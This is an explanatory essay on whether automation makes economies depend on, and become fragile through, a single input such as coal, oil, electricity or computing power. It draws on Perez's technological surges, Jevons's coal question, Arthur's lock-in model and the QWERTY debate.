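# Does automating production tie economies to one resource and make them fragile?

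## What it means for an economy to depend on one input

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Over the past two centuries, those machines have mostly run on coal, oil or electricity. Economists and historians disagree about what happens when a whole economy runs on one such input. Some think the economy comes to depend on it in a way that is hard to undo, and suffers badly when supply fails. Others expect buyers and inventors to find a way round any shortage, given time. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence, which runs on computing power, the capacity of chips and data centres to run calculations.

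### From hand looms to steam looms

Weaving is a simple example of this exchange. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, puts the number of weavers in Britain at close to a quarter of a million at the peak, around 1810 to 1820. Most worked in their own cottages and drove the shuttle with their own muscles. Richard Guest, in *The Steam Loom* (1823), described a factory of 200 steam-driven looms where 25 men and 100 people under twenty wove 700 pieces of shirting a week. Guest reckoned that hand weavers would need 875 looms to match it, a figure that allows generously for weavers who were ill, very young or busy with housework. Even at the pace of his best hand weavers, two pieces a week, the same output would have taken 350 looms, so the factory still needed far fewer weavers.

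An engine and its coal made up the difference. In Allen's model mill, a 10-horsepower steam engine drives 100 looms, so Guest's factory would have needed about 20 horsepower whenever it ran. By 1850, according to Spartacus Educational's *Power Loom*, Britain had 250,000 cotton power looms. The pattern extended beyond cloth. *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came*, an essay on Allen's wider work, gives the general rule that where labour is expensive and energy and capital are cheap, it is profitable to build machines that use energy.

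Under the new arrangement, an engine failure stopped every loom the engine drove, whereas a cottage weaver's illness had stopped only one. Workers understood this early. The Ecologist's *Fossil Capital* recounts how strikers in the "Plug Riots" of 1842 halted steam engines by pulling the plug.

The story contains three questions that are easy to run together.

Automation can create a need for power without creating dependence on one cheap and versatile input. Looms needed power, but that power did not have to come from coal. Malm (2013), in *The Origins of Fossil Capital*, counts 84 engines from Boulton & Watt, the leading maker, in British cotton mills in 1800, against about a thousand water wheels. Steam overtook water only between the mid-1820s and the late 1830s. Mechanisation therefore explains why the mills needed a source of power, but not why nearly all of them settled on steam, which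 then spread to other industries and to ships.

Dependence on one input can be brief or long-lasting. A mill that switched to steam might move to a better power source within a few years, or its engines, suppliers and location in a coal-burning town might keep it on steam for generations.

Here, an economy is fragile if a modest or brief loss of one input causes a large loss of output or welfare. It can depend on an input without being fragile in this sense. For example, two mills may need the same amount of coal, but if one has a month's supply in its yard and the other has none, a two-week stoppage at the mine closes only the second.

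### Small in cost, large in consequence

The obvious way to measure an economy's dependence on an input is by its cost. Economists use the cost share, which is spending on the input as a fraction of the value of all the goods and services the economy produces. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes this figure for energy in the United States.

An input's share of costs is a poor guide to how much production depends on it. In Allen's accounts for a power-loom mill in the early 1800s, a piece of cloth sold for 279 pence. The yarn cost 189 pence and the coal for the engine a little over 3, about 1.2 per cent of the price. Spinning the yarn also took power, so the full share was somewhat higher. Coal for the engine cost only a little more than the flour used to stiffen the thread, but the mill could not weave without it.

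Electricity is a modern example of an input that matters more than its sales suggest. The economist David Baqaee points out in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021) that the US electricity production industry and the retailer Walmart each have sales of roughly 3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). Pielke (2026), in *The Shrinking Economic Weight of Energy*, puts retail spending on electricity at about 1.9 per cent of GDP for 2024. But losing half the country's electricity would do much more harm than losing half of Walmart, because shoppers could go to other shops, while factories, hospitals and the other shops themselves could not get power elsewhere.

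A plentiful input is cheap because its price reflects the value of one more unit when there is already enough. Buyers pay the same low price for the most essential units, which are worth far more. The input's share of costs is still a correct guide to the effects of small changes. Economist Charles Hulten's theorem shows that, in a perfectly competitive economy, a slight gain or loss of productivity in one industry changes total output in proportion to that industry's sales. The cost share can mislead for large cuts because, as Baqaee explains, the share itself changes. After a cut in electricity, spending on it would rise sharply as users bid for what remained, whereas a shock to Walmart would shrink Walmart's share.

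On 25 February 2025, a transmission line fault cut off power to more than 90 per cent of Chile's population. Most customers lost power at about a quarter past three in the afternoon and got it back around midnight. In *Zero Energy Day*, Gonzales, Ito and Reguant (2026) found that economic transactions fell by 35 per cent that day, although the morning had been normal, and that people recovered about half of the lost transactions over the following days. According to the fuller account by Gonzales and colleagues, shops selling durable goods recovered much of their trade, while sellers of perishable or time-bound goods mostly did not. Card payments and receipts don't measure output directly, since production may have continued where sales stopped, or stopped without showing up in the sales data. Still, losing electricity, a small item in the national accounts, halted much of the country's trade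 within minutes, though the damage from this short outage was a good deal smaller than the first day suggested.

### How readily something else will do

What separates electricity from Walmart is the ease of replacement, and economists have a measure for it. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which the ratio between two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one per cent. Suppose coal doubles in price relative to labour:

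| Elasticity of substitution | Coal used per worker | Spending on coal relative to wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | falls by about 7 per cent | nearly doubles |
| 1 | halves | stays the same |
| 2 | falls to a quarter | halves |

When the elasticity of substitution between an input and other inputs is near zero, producers can hardly replace the input. They keep buying it at almost any price, so its share of costs rises as it becomes scarcer. When the elasticity is above one, the input's share of costs falls as it becomes scarcer.

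An input's elasticity depends on how long producers have to adjust. In the short run they must work with the machines they own, and a loom that needs a tenth of a horsepower needs it whatever coal costs. In the long run they can buy different machines, move, or change what they make. Pielke gives the example of gasoline. Cheaper electricity will not displace it by itself, because people must first replace every combustion engine on the road, which takes decades. American spending on gasoline fell from over 5 per cent of GDP in 1980 to 1.52 per cent in 2024, but drivers who need fuel this week have no more alternatives than drivers did then.

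Producers can also go years without substituting one input for another, then switch quickly when relative prices change. The power looms that had ruined Britain's cotton hand weavers by the 1840s could weave linen with only minor changes, yet linen makers in Ulster kept using hand looms. Allen attributes this to Irish wages: a weaver's labour cost about a shilling a day, and no machine could do the work much more cheaply. Then famine and emigration cut the labour force, wages rose in the 1850s, and power looms spread. Ulster's manufacturers had replaced their dependence on cheap labour with a dependence on power.

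### Staying by choice and staying because others stay

Even in the long run, producers may not move to the better alternative. A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. Railway gauge is an example. In *Path Dependence*, Puffert traces the standard gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches between the rails, to the horse-drawn coal carts of a few mines near Newcastle. George Stephenson knew that width and kept it for the first modern railways. Most engineers since have favoured a broader gauge, but over half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's.

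Three conditions keep railways on an old track width. Track and rolling stock last a long time. Wheels have to fit rails, so a company that replaces one at a time must stick to the old width. Track widths also have increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive the more people use it. A line gains from matching its neighbours because trains can run from one to the other.

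Such a process can lead to lock-in, where switching to an alternative has become so costly that no single user will do it, even if all would gain by switching together. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, describes lock-in as a state that a system cannot leave without some outside shock.

Lock-in differs from preferring the best option, though the two look alike from outside because everyone keeps using the same thing. Someone who prefers an option on its merits would keep it even if others had chosen differently, while someone who is locked in would follow the others. For example, a railway company that uses standard gauge would build broad gauge in a country of broad-gauge lines. Lock-in isn't necessarily harmful. David insists that a system can lock in to an outcome as good as any other available, and that path dependence alone implies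 nothing about waste.

Economists disagree about how often economies lock in to something worse. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whose case Puffert sets out, argue that if switching would cost more than it gained, staying is the most efficient choice available, and that if it would gain more than it cost, somebody will find a way to profit by arranging it. They therefore expect harmful lock-in to occur almost never. David replies that the cost of switching may itself result from earlier choices, and that people could have avoided it by choosing differently at the start. That seems right, but it concerns past decisions. People deciding what an economy should do now still face the cost of switching, whatever caused it.

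Cotton manufacturers switched from water power to coal even though water was plentiful and cheaper per horsepower. Malm cites estimates for 1840 of £59 per horsepower for water and £86 for steam, and a survey of eleven rivers in the textile districts which found that mills in 1838 used at most 7.2 per cent of the power available in any of them. Malm argues that manufacturers switched because steam gave them more control over their workers. Steam may also have been cheaper overall, since the cost per horsepower leaves out what an owner paid to find and keep workers beside a remote stream. Either way, manufacturers were not locked into coal when they chose it, though lock-in might explain why industry stayed with it.

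### Using a resource and living by selling it

An economy can depend on a resource to run its production or for the income from selling it. Britain in 1850 mined three and a half times as much coal as the United States, France, Germany, Belgium and Austria-Hungary combined, and burned most of it at home. Its factories needed coal to run. An oil exporter that sells nearly all it pumps depends on oil for income, because its government and importers rely on the revenue even if few of its own machines run on oil.

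Economies that use a resource and economies that sell it are exposed to opposite price changes. A high price hurts users and enriches sellers, and a price collapse does the reverse. Only a physical interruption, such as a blocked shipping route, is likely to hurt both, because users lose an input and sellers lose income. A resource's share of costs understates what a user stands to lose, as in the examples of the loom and the power station, but the share of a seller's income that comes from oil is a fair first measure of its exposure. Much of the writing on the "resource curse", the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow slowly or govern badly, is about sellers, and its findings do not apply to economies that only use the resource. Automation makes a country a user. Whether it also becomes a seller depends on what it has in the ground or, in the case of computing power,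 on who owns the chips and the factories that make them.

### Four positions

Carlota Perez, a historian of technology, holds that each great wave of new machines forms around a key input that is cheap, plentiful and usable almost everywhere. W. Brian Arthur and Paul David emphasise early choices, which can lock an economy into a technology. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur 1989) models how chance events can commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily efficient and that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily shift. Many other economists expect prices to end dependence on an input, because when it becomes scarce its price rises, users need to make do with less of it and inventors look for substitutes. Most recently, economists have modelled an economy in which machines can do all the work, and concluded that output would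 then depend on one input, computing power.

Perez and Arthur could both be right, since Perez mainly explains how a dependence begins and Arthur why it persists. Arthur disagrees more directly with those who expect price changes to make producers switch inputs. Who is right depends largely on how big the elasticity of substitution becomes once producers have had ten or thirty years to adjust.

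## The view that each wave of machines is built around one cheap input

After the cotton mills turned to steam, other industries followed. Perez (2009), in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, offers a general reason why so many different users settle on the same input at about the same time. Perez divides industrial history since 1771 into five technological revolutions. Each is a cluster of new industries that supply one another, and each takes about half a century to spread through the rest of the economy, a process Perez calls a great surge of development. Every cluster has a key input near its centre.

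### Four conditions for a key input

Perez sets four conditions for this input. It must be obviously cheap and getting cheaper, its supply must look inexhaustible for the foreseeable future, it must have uses almost everywhere, and it must be able to make capital and labour more powerful while lowering their cost.

Firms buy machines that last for decades, so they care about the input's expected price and supply as well as what it costs today. A key input must also have many uses. Raw cotton became much cheaper in the late eighteenth century too, but it is good mainly for making cloth. Salt meets the first three conditions fairly well but fails the last, since cheaper salt does little to increase what a worker or a machine can make in a day.

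### How the rest of the economy lines up behind it

Once an input becomes cheap, a machine that uses a lot of it can produce goods for less than one that needs more labour or a more expensive material, so engineers and investors favour designs that use it. New transport links then lower costs again by making each delivery cheaper and letting a factory reach more customers, so that it can grow and spread its overheads over more goods. Perez's example is Wedgwood's pottery, which broke when mules carried it over rough roads but could be shipped all over the world once it travelled by canal.

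Firms also reorganise, as British banking did in the railway age, when the penny post, the telegraph and the national rail network turned isolated local banks into national chains of branches. Competitors copy whatever works, and in time engineers, managers and customers come to regard it as common sense. Perez calls these shared habits a techno-economic paradigm.

The table gives Perez's inputs, industries and infrastructures, with the dates from Perez and Murray Leach (2022), in *Technological Revolutions*.

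| Surge | Key input | Most visible users | New infrastructure | Typical organisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1771–1828 | Water power | Textile machinery | Canals | Factories with strict timekeeping |
| 1829–1874 | Coal | Iron steam engines | National railways | Industrial cities, national networks |
| 1875–1907 | Steel | Steel steamships | Transcontinental railways, steamship routes | Giant plants, cost accounting |
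| 1908–1970 | Oil | Cars, electrical appliances | Roads, electricity | Mass production, management pyramids |
| From 1971 | Microprocessors | Computers, software, mobile phones | Internet | Networks of firms |

Perez's definition of the cheap input covers materials as well as fuels, so it includes steel. Steel went into the ships, rails, bridges and chemical plants of the late nineteenth century, and into the power grid. Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, argues that without cheap steel there could have been no electrical equipment or long-distance cables.

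As a surge goes on, products that fit the key input become easier to sell, and other products become harder to sell. Perez, in *Technological revolutions, paradigm shifts and socio-institutional change*, gives the example of frozen food. Once shops and homes have freezers, a company can launch a new frozen dish without persuading anyone to buy a freezer. An invention that does not fit may be wasted for years. Manufacturers first used transistors to make portable radios, and left the far larger possibilities of computing until later. Perez cites Arthur on lock-in here, and other writers have since applied the idea to fossil fuels as "carbon lock-in".

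All this lowers the elasticity of substitution, because during a surge people acquire machines, buildings and skills that suit the key input.

### Oil, from the car to the wheat field

Perez dates the oil age from 1908, when the first Model T left Ford's plant in Detroit. Oil powered cars, lorries, tractors, aircraft, ships and some power stations, but the car shows most clearly how one machine leads to others.

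A car needs roads, fuel and spare parts. Networks of parts suppliers, dealers and service stations grew up around it, and so did shopping centres that customers could reach only by driving. Ford's assembly line made cars cheap enough for people like Ford's own workers, whose average wage Ford more than doubled. With a car, a family could live far from a railway station, and builders put up houses at the edges of cities. Perez calls construction an "induced" branch, since house-building was not a new technology but each new suburb enlarged the market for cars, refrigerators and washing machines. Those appliances needed electricity in every home.

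Fuel got cheaper partly because plants got bigger. Perez cites Chilton's Law, an engineering rule that doubling a process plant's capacity raises its investment cost by only two-thirds. Each doubling therefore cuts the cost per unit of capacity by about a sixth, which gave firms a reason to keep building bigger plants. Refiners also improved their methods to get more gasoline and less of the cheaper, heavier products from each barrel.

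Petrochemicals brought oil into industries that did not use it as fuel. According to Perez, manufacturers in the advanced economies began to recognise the potential uses of polystyrene, nylon and synthetic rubber in the 1930s. These materials replaced natural ones in clothing, packaging, tyres and building, which ruined the economies of several countries that had exported the natural materials. Detergents and pharmaceuticals based on the same chemistry came later. Each material had its own makers and customers, so a family that never bought a car could still depend on oil for its clothes and medicine.

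Farming also came to depend on oil. The "green revolution" combined oil-driven machinery with petrochemical fertilisers, herbicides and pesticides, and Perez notes that it led to single-crop farming over large areas and changed who owned the land. By then a rise in the price of oil could make bread more expensive by raising the cost of running tractors and making fertiliser, as well as the cost of delivery.

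### What Perez found in the 1970s

Perez came to this theory through an oil shock. In the mid-1970s she was on a research team in Venezuela connected with Juan Pablo Pérez Alfonzo, the promoter of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. As she told Lebdioui (2025) in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*, the price of oil had jumped from about $2 to $7.50 a barrel, when it normally moved by a few cents. The team believed that the oil companies had suggested the rise because they needed it to make their investments in Alaska and the North Sea profitable. It also suspected a deeper cause and asked Perez to look for one.

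She reviewed the main technologies developed since the car had displaced trains, horses and trams. All of them, including those in agriculture, used oil or electricity or contained petrochemicals. She concluded that a higher oil price would hit factories and households very hard because oil had been cheap for so long. She then asked what would replace it, noticed that the cost of microelectronics was falling, and decided that "cheap microelectronics would replace cheap oil as the driver of innovation".

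This recollection dates from about fifty years later and describes a survey of technologies, without estimating how much output each one accounted for. It is good evidence that oil had spread very widely, but weaker evidence for dependence on a single input, because "oil or electricity" names two inputs. According to the EIA's historical figures, coal generated a little under half of US electricity in both 1950 and 1970, and oil little more than a tenth.

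Perez expects each dependence to end because people run out of good ideas for using the input long before they run out of the input. Household appliances began with the refrigerator and the washing machine and, as Perez puts it, petered out with the electric can-opener and the electric carving knife. Later products also saturate their markets sooner. Air conditioning, introduced in 1954, took 24 years to reach 90 per cent of cars made in the United States, while radial tyres, introduced in 1970, took less than eight. Because the industries of one surge grow up together, they tend to mature together. Profits then come under pressure across much of the economy, and investors look for something radically new. She told Lebdioui that this happened in the 1970s, when the mass-production industries had exhausted their possibilities.

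In this account, an input stops leading innovation when its wave ends, but people may go on using more of it for decades. *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, by Nuvolari, reports that steam power capacity in British industry grew more than sixfold, from 1.37 million horsepower in 1870 to 9.12 million in 1907. Nearly all of that growth came after steam's surge had ended on Perez's dates. A country could move from the age of coal to the age of steel and depend on coal more than ever. Similarly, microprocessors can replace oil as the focus of investors' excitement, but they cannot replace it as fuel for lorries.

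### Jevons and the price of coal

The English economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question* in 1865, in the middle of what Perez calls the age of steam and railways. His view of coal anticipated much of what she would later say about key inputs. Britain used coal to smelt its iron and power its engines and trains, and Jevons placed it above every other commodity as "the material energy of the country". He thought Britain outsold its rivals largely because its coal was cheap.

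Jevons was much less sure that coal would stay cheap. He argued that as miners worked out the shallow seams they would have to go deeper, where it is hotter and where lifting coal and pumping water cost more. The price would rise long before the coal was gone, and industry would drift to countries with easier seams, above all the United States. Perez, by contrast, lists coal as inexhaustible for the foreseeable future.

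Jevons argued that using fuel more efficiently leads people to use more of it, so better engines would not make the coal last. This claim is now known as the Jevons paradox. If an engine does the same work on half the coal, the fuel cost of that work halves. If users then buy more than twice as much work, total coal use rises. In modern economic terms, this happens when the price elasticity of demand for the work is above one.

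His best example was Scottish iron. Between 1830 and 1863, he reported, ironmakers cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third of its earlier level, yet their total coal consumption rose tenfold, so Scotland's iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. But these figures overstate the effect of efficiency. Cheaper smelting let Scotland take business from other ironmaking districts, so coal use in Britain as a whole rose by less than the Scottish figure suggests, and railway building would have raised the demand for iron in any case. The paradox is most likely to hold when a cheaper service opens up new uses, as steam did in the nineteenth century. It is less likely to hold for home heating, because a family whose house is already warm will probably keep most of the saving from a better boiler.

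Jevons projected British coal output forward from 83.6 million tons in 1861 at 3.5 per cent a year, the rate he had found for the recent past. At that rate, output would reach about 2,600 million tons a year by 1961. The running total to 1970 came to more than 100,000 million tons, which exceeded the roughly 83,500 million tons that the geologist Edward Hull had estimated lay within 4,000 feet of the surface. Jevons drew up the series to show that the growth had to stop. He did not believe Britain would ever mine 2,600 million tons in a year, and he expected people to notice the check on growth within a century.

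The growth did stop. British output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913, well below the roughly 500 million that Jevons's series would have reached by then, and had fallen to about 190 million by 1961. The United States had long overtaken Britain as an industrial power, as he feared. But he was wrong about what would follow. He had considered petroleum, wind, water and the tides, and concluded that none could replace coal. Oil and gas later replaced coal for many uses, and Britain gave up its mines and finally its coal-fired power stations while becoming far richer. Jevons was right that the economy of 1865 could not do without cheap coal, but he assumed the same would be true of later economies.

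### Wrigley and the economy that lived off the land

Before coal, economies depended on land. The historian E. A. Wrigley, in *Continuity, Chance and Change* (1988), called these organic economies. Food, fodder, timber, wool, leather and most fuel came from plants, or from animals that ate plants. People and animals did most of the work, and growing their food took land. Ironmasters smelted with charcoal, so making more iron meant cutting more wood. Because all these uses competed for the same fields and forests, growth in one industry eventually took land from another.

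Coal removed that limit, because it is the stored growth of ancient plants and takes up hardly any land. An acre of managed woodland yields roughly two tons of dry wood a year, which gives about as much heat as one ton of coal. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), Wrigley estimated that by 1850 replacing the coal the country burned would have taken some 48 million acres of woodland, about one and a half times the area of England.

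In Wrigley's account, economies that came to rely on coal had previously relied on the harvest, which could fail from one year to the next, so mechanisation replaced one dependence with another that allowed much more growth. This does not mean that coal caused the growth. *How to evaluate the Importance of oil in economic growth* (2006) points out that historians still dispute coal's role in the Industrial Revolution, and that describing an economy's increasing use of coal does not explain why it grew. Wrigley also sees one great change, from an economy limited by land to one based on minerals, whereas Perez sees a new key input every fifty years or so.

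### One input or several

Perez thinks it takes a set of strongly connected innovations, generally including a cheap input, to transform an economy, not just one technology. The evidence favours this cautious version of the theory over one in which each era runs on a single input.

Coal and water power overlapped from the beginning. In *Technological Transformations and Long Waves*, Ayres (1989) dates the first transformation from about 1775 and describes it as already a move from charcoal and water power to large-scale use of coal. He adds that the canals, which Perez treats as the infrastructure of the age of water power, mainly carried coal. This is compatible with Malm's finding that cotton mills in 1800 still ran mostly on water, because water turned the machinery while coal supplied much of the heat.

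Ayres treats steel, oil, electricity and the internal-combustion engine as parts of a single transformation between 1870 and 1895, and describes the same industries as still leading growth after the Second World War. Perez splits this into an age of steel and an age of oil. The oil age also relied on other fuels, since coal generated much of its electricity and most of its nitrogen fertiliser came to depend on natural gas.

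Coal's reach was also narrower than the phrase "age of steam" suggests. According to Nuvolari's figures, mining, textiles and metal manufacture accounted for 88 per cent of steam power in British industry in 1870. Workers in many other trades still used hand tools late in the century, as did some workers in the industries with the most engines. The concentration of steam power in three industries is better evidence of coal's limited reach than the share of steam engines in the capital stock of mining and manufacturing, which was about 10 per cent in 1870. An input can matter more than its share of capital or costs suggests, and the 10 per cent figure excludes railways. The concentration suggests that a stoppage in the coalfields in 1870 would have shut the mills and ironworks at once, but would have affected cobblers and tailors mainly through their customers, their supplies and their home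 fires.

### Whether the theory could turn out to be wrong

Scholars divide the same history differently. Perez and Murray Leach report that the management writers Brynjolfsson and McAfee count two machine ages, the economist Robert Gordon three industrial revolutions, and Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum four. Perez and Murray Leach hold that nobody can judge such frameworks correct or incorrect, because each author divides history to answer a different question. That is a reasonable defence of a way of telling history, but it makes the theory much less useful for prediction. A pattern that no evidence could contradict gives no reason to expect a new key input to arrive on schedule.

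The usual statistical test looks for long swings in growth. Ayres reports a test by the economists Bieshaar and Kleinknecht, who found strong evidence of such waves since 1890. The evidence before then was weak for Britain, France, Germany and the United States, and stronger for some smaller open economies such as Belgium and Sweden. A negative result would not refute Perez's surges, because she does not define them by growth rates. Francisco Louçã, who wrote a history of long waves with the economist Christopher Freeman, argues on BBVA OpenMind that totals such as GDP conceal as much as they reveal about changes in the structure of an economy. He may well be right, but his argument leaves open what would count as evidence for or against the surges.

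The four conditions are easier to check than the surges. It is hard to show that coal met the first, low cost, because by Malm's figures steam power still cost more than water power after most cotton mills had switched. Perez could answer that owners were willing to pay more for an engine because it supplied power wherever they wanted it. Then "cheap" has to include the value of location, and anyone testing the theory would have to decide how to measure that value before knowing which input industry adopted.

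Timing is another difficulty. In Perez's scheme, each surge moves from a speculative period through a crash to a golden age, provided that governments step in to spread the gains. The post-war boom began about four decades after the Model T, but more than five decades after the first microprocessor, she is still waiting for the equivalent. Perez says that the present revolution has lasted much longer than earlier ones. By the dates in the table, though, the oil age lasted 62 years, so the golden age is late but the revolution is not unusually long. She blames politics for the delay and may be right, but if politics can always explain a delay, the theory is compatible with a delay of any length.

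Her best evidence is a prediction she made in the 1970s, when computers were still rare. She looked for an input that was cheap, getting cheaper and useful almost everywhere, and correctly picked microelectronics as the successor to oil. One success does not establish a cycle, but it suggests that these conditions are a sensible guide to which inputs will spread.

Artificial intelligence is also hard to classify. Perez compares it to plastics, a major innovation that arrived midway through a surge, because AI depends on the internet and powerful microprocessors. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, suggests that it may be a distinct general purpose technology, meaning one with many uses that raises productivity throughout the economy, as steam and electricity did. In Perez's view, the dependence on cheap computing began in 1971, and the industries that grew up around it are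 already well developed. If AI starts a surge of its own, most of the development around computing power is still to come.

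## The view that early choices lock an economy in

Perez explains why many users take up the same input at about the same time. The economist W. Brian Arthur asked whether luck can decide such a choice, and how the choice can outlast the reasons for it. His theory is about competing technologies, so it needs some adapting to explain why a whole economy stays with coal or oil.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody minds which side of the road to drive on. At first people drive on both sides. Then one side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and everyone else switches to that side. Nobody could have predicted the winning side from the drivers' tastes. A small reward for using the other side would then persuade nobody to switch, because no driver wants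 to be there alone.

### Two technologies and a queue of buyers

Arthur's 1989 model puts this view in numerical form. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each must choose immediately. There are two types of buyer, in equal numbers, and they arrive in random order. Before anyone has adopted either technology, one type values A at 10 and B at 8, and the other values A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value, because makers improve it as they gain experience.

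Suppose buyers choose between two products, A and B. Each buyer gets a benefit of 10 from the product they prefer or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier buyer of the product they choose. When 60 people have bought A and 45 have bought B, a buyer who prefers A gets 16 from A and 12.5 from B, and picks A. A buyer who prefers B gets 14 from A and 14.5 from B, and picks B. If the next six buyers all happen to prefer A, its lead grows to 66 to 45. The next buyer who prefers B then gets 14.6 from A and 14.5 from B, and picks A. From then on every buyer picks A, and each purchase widens the gap.

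The threshold is a lead of 20, which is the strength of a buyer's preference (2) divided by the benefit from each earlier adopter (0.1). Until the lead passes 20, each buyer moves it up or down by one, as if by a coin toss. With enough buyers, one technology is certain to get more than 20 ahead. If the two start level, each has an even chance of winning, and it takes 441 buyers on average (21 times 21) for one to win.

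If earlier adopters made no difference, each type of buyer would keep to its favourite technology and the market would split about evenly. The same would happen if each adoption made a technology less attractive, because buyers would turn away from whichever was ahead. In both cases the order of arrival stops mattering as the market grows. With increasing returns it decides the result, even though the buyers behave rationally throughout. Arthur calls the order of arrival a "small event", meaning something that an observer who knows all the costs and preferences would still not know.

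In the model, a modest subsidy may do nothing once A is far ahead. A payment of slightly more than 0.1 would win back the next B-lover when A leads by 21, but it would take more than 8 when A leads by 100.

### When the worse technology wins

In that example neither technology is better overall, since half the buyers are disappointed whichever wins. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, reproduces and criticises another example from Arthur's 1989 paper, in which all buyers are alike. A gives the first ten buyers 10 each, and its value rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. B starts at 4 but rises by 3 with every ten. The first buyer takes A, which makes A more attractive to the next, and nobody ever buys B. Yet a hundred buyers of A get 1,450 between them, and a hundred buyers of B would have got 1,750. (Liebowitz and Margolis print 2,090 for B, which is the total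 for 110 buyers.) Nobody makes a mistake, since the early buyers had no reason to bear a loss on B for the sake of later ones.

This kind of lock-in requires several conditions, most of which Arthur set out himself. The benefits of adoption must keep growing. If they level off because engineers have learned most of what there is to learn, the two technologies can share the market indefinitely. Buyers must be unable to wait, since anyone who could would let others go first. A buyer's benefit must depend on how many people chose the technology earlier, not on how many will choose it later. Neither technology can have an owner, because an owner could cut the price to attract early buyers. There must also be many buyers, since a lead of 21 would hardly ever arise in a market of fifty people.

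Other assumptions matter less. Arthur found the same pattern with more than two technologies and with unequal numbers of the two types of buyer. If buyers' tastes vary by degrees, they shift gradually towards the leader instead of all switching at a sharp threshold. He also thought that foresight would often make lock-in worse. When the technology is a shared standard, people choose the one they expect to win, and their expectation can make it win even if they had little reason for it.

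### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which Paul David described in his 1985 article *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Early typewriters had many layouts, most often alphabetical. Christopher Sholes found that alphabetical order jammed the type bars of his machine, so he rearranged the letters until the bars for most words came up from different directions. Remington began making his machines in 1873. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because employers had the machines.

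David argues that the same three conditions keep keyboard layouts and railway gauges in place: parts that have to match, advantages of scale, and investments that last. In typing, the machine has to match the finger movements the typist has learned, and the lasting investment is the typist's training. David later added that the Remington engineers could not have foreseen touch-typing, the skill that would do most to preserve their layout.

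Jamming stopped being a problem long ago. In 1932 August Dvorak, an American educational psychologist, designed a layout that put the most common letters under the strongest fingers. David repeated a claim that a typist who retrained on it would recover the cost within ten days of starting. Arthur had earlier repeated a report that it was 35 per cent faster. If either figure were right, the world would have wasted a great deal of typing time.

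The ten-day claim goes back to a 1944 US Navy trial, which Liebowitz and Margolis examined in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's layout and reported that their speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute after about 83 hours of practice. But the Navy's standard for a competent typist was 50 words a minute, so they had started out weak and would probably have improved with practice on any keyboard. A comparison group that practised on QWERTY gained less, but the Navy did not explain how it had chosen the two groups, and it measured their starting speeds in different ways. Dvorak held the patent on his layout, was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion, and seems to have been involved in the study.

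A government trial in 1956 found evidence against switching to the Dvorak layout. Earle Strong retrained ten typists on Dvorak, and they needed more than 25 days at four hours a day to regain their old speed. He then had ten QWERTY typists of similar skill practise alongside them, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Dvorak's supporters accused Strong of bias, and ten people are too few to settle much. Later estimates by ergonomists mostly put Dvorak a few per cent ahead. At 5 per cent, a typist who lost 100 working hours to retraining would need about 2,000 hours of typing to recover them, which is roughly a year of full-time typing. Computers can now change layout at no cost, yet most people still learn QWERTY, which fits a small advantage better than a large one.

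### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis divided path dependence into three degrees, according to whether it caused a loss and whether anyone could have avoided that loss.

- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Arthur mentions a fifteenth-century clock in Florence cathedral whose hands run anticlockwise. Clockmakers later settled on the other direction, and nobody is worse off for it.
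- **Second degree:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but the people who made it could not have known.
- **Third degree:** people could have known that something else was better, a workable way of getting it existed, and they still took or kept the worse option.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only third-degree path dependence conflicts with standard economics, and that nobody has documented a case of it in a market. David's claim that typists' faster work on the Dvorak keyboard would cover the cost of retraining them within ten days would be such a case if it were true.

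Their theoretical argument is that the owner of a better technology has a reason to subsidize its early buyers. In Arthur's second example, someone who held the patent on B could pay the first ten buyers 6 each and the next ten 3 each. After twenty sales B would be worth 10, as much as an untried A, and would need no further subsidy. The owner would have spent about 90 on a technology worth 300 more than A over a hundred buyers, and could recover the money from later customers. Liebowitz and Margolis make the same argument about towns, where a landowner can offer low rents to the first firms because later ones will pay more.

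They also dispute the claim, made by Arthur and other writers on path dependence, that the VHS format beat a better rival, Sony's Betamax, through luck and early gains. Betamax came first, in April 1975, and Sony had the American market almost to itself for two years. But its cassette held only an hour of tape at first, and the larger VHS cassette could always hold more. The American firm RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine in the summer of 1977. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by more than two to one by the middle of 1979. By 1984 every maker except Sony had adopted VHS. Reviewers found little difference in picture quality.

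This is good evidence against the idea that a modest head start decides which competitor wins. It is weaker evidence against increasing returns, because the market still ended up with one format. The early lead was also small, since most households that would eventually buy a recorder had not yet bought one.

### David's replies

David mainly objects to how Liebowitz and Margolis define their terms. He uses "path dependence" to describe a process, whereas they classify results, and they define third-degree path dependence so strictly that it can hardly occur. If switching would leave everyone better off after all the costs of arranging it, sensible people would already have switched, so it is no surprise that examples are rare.

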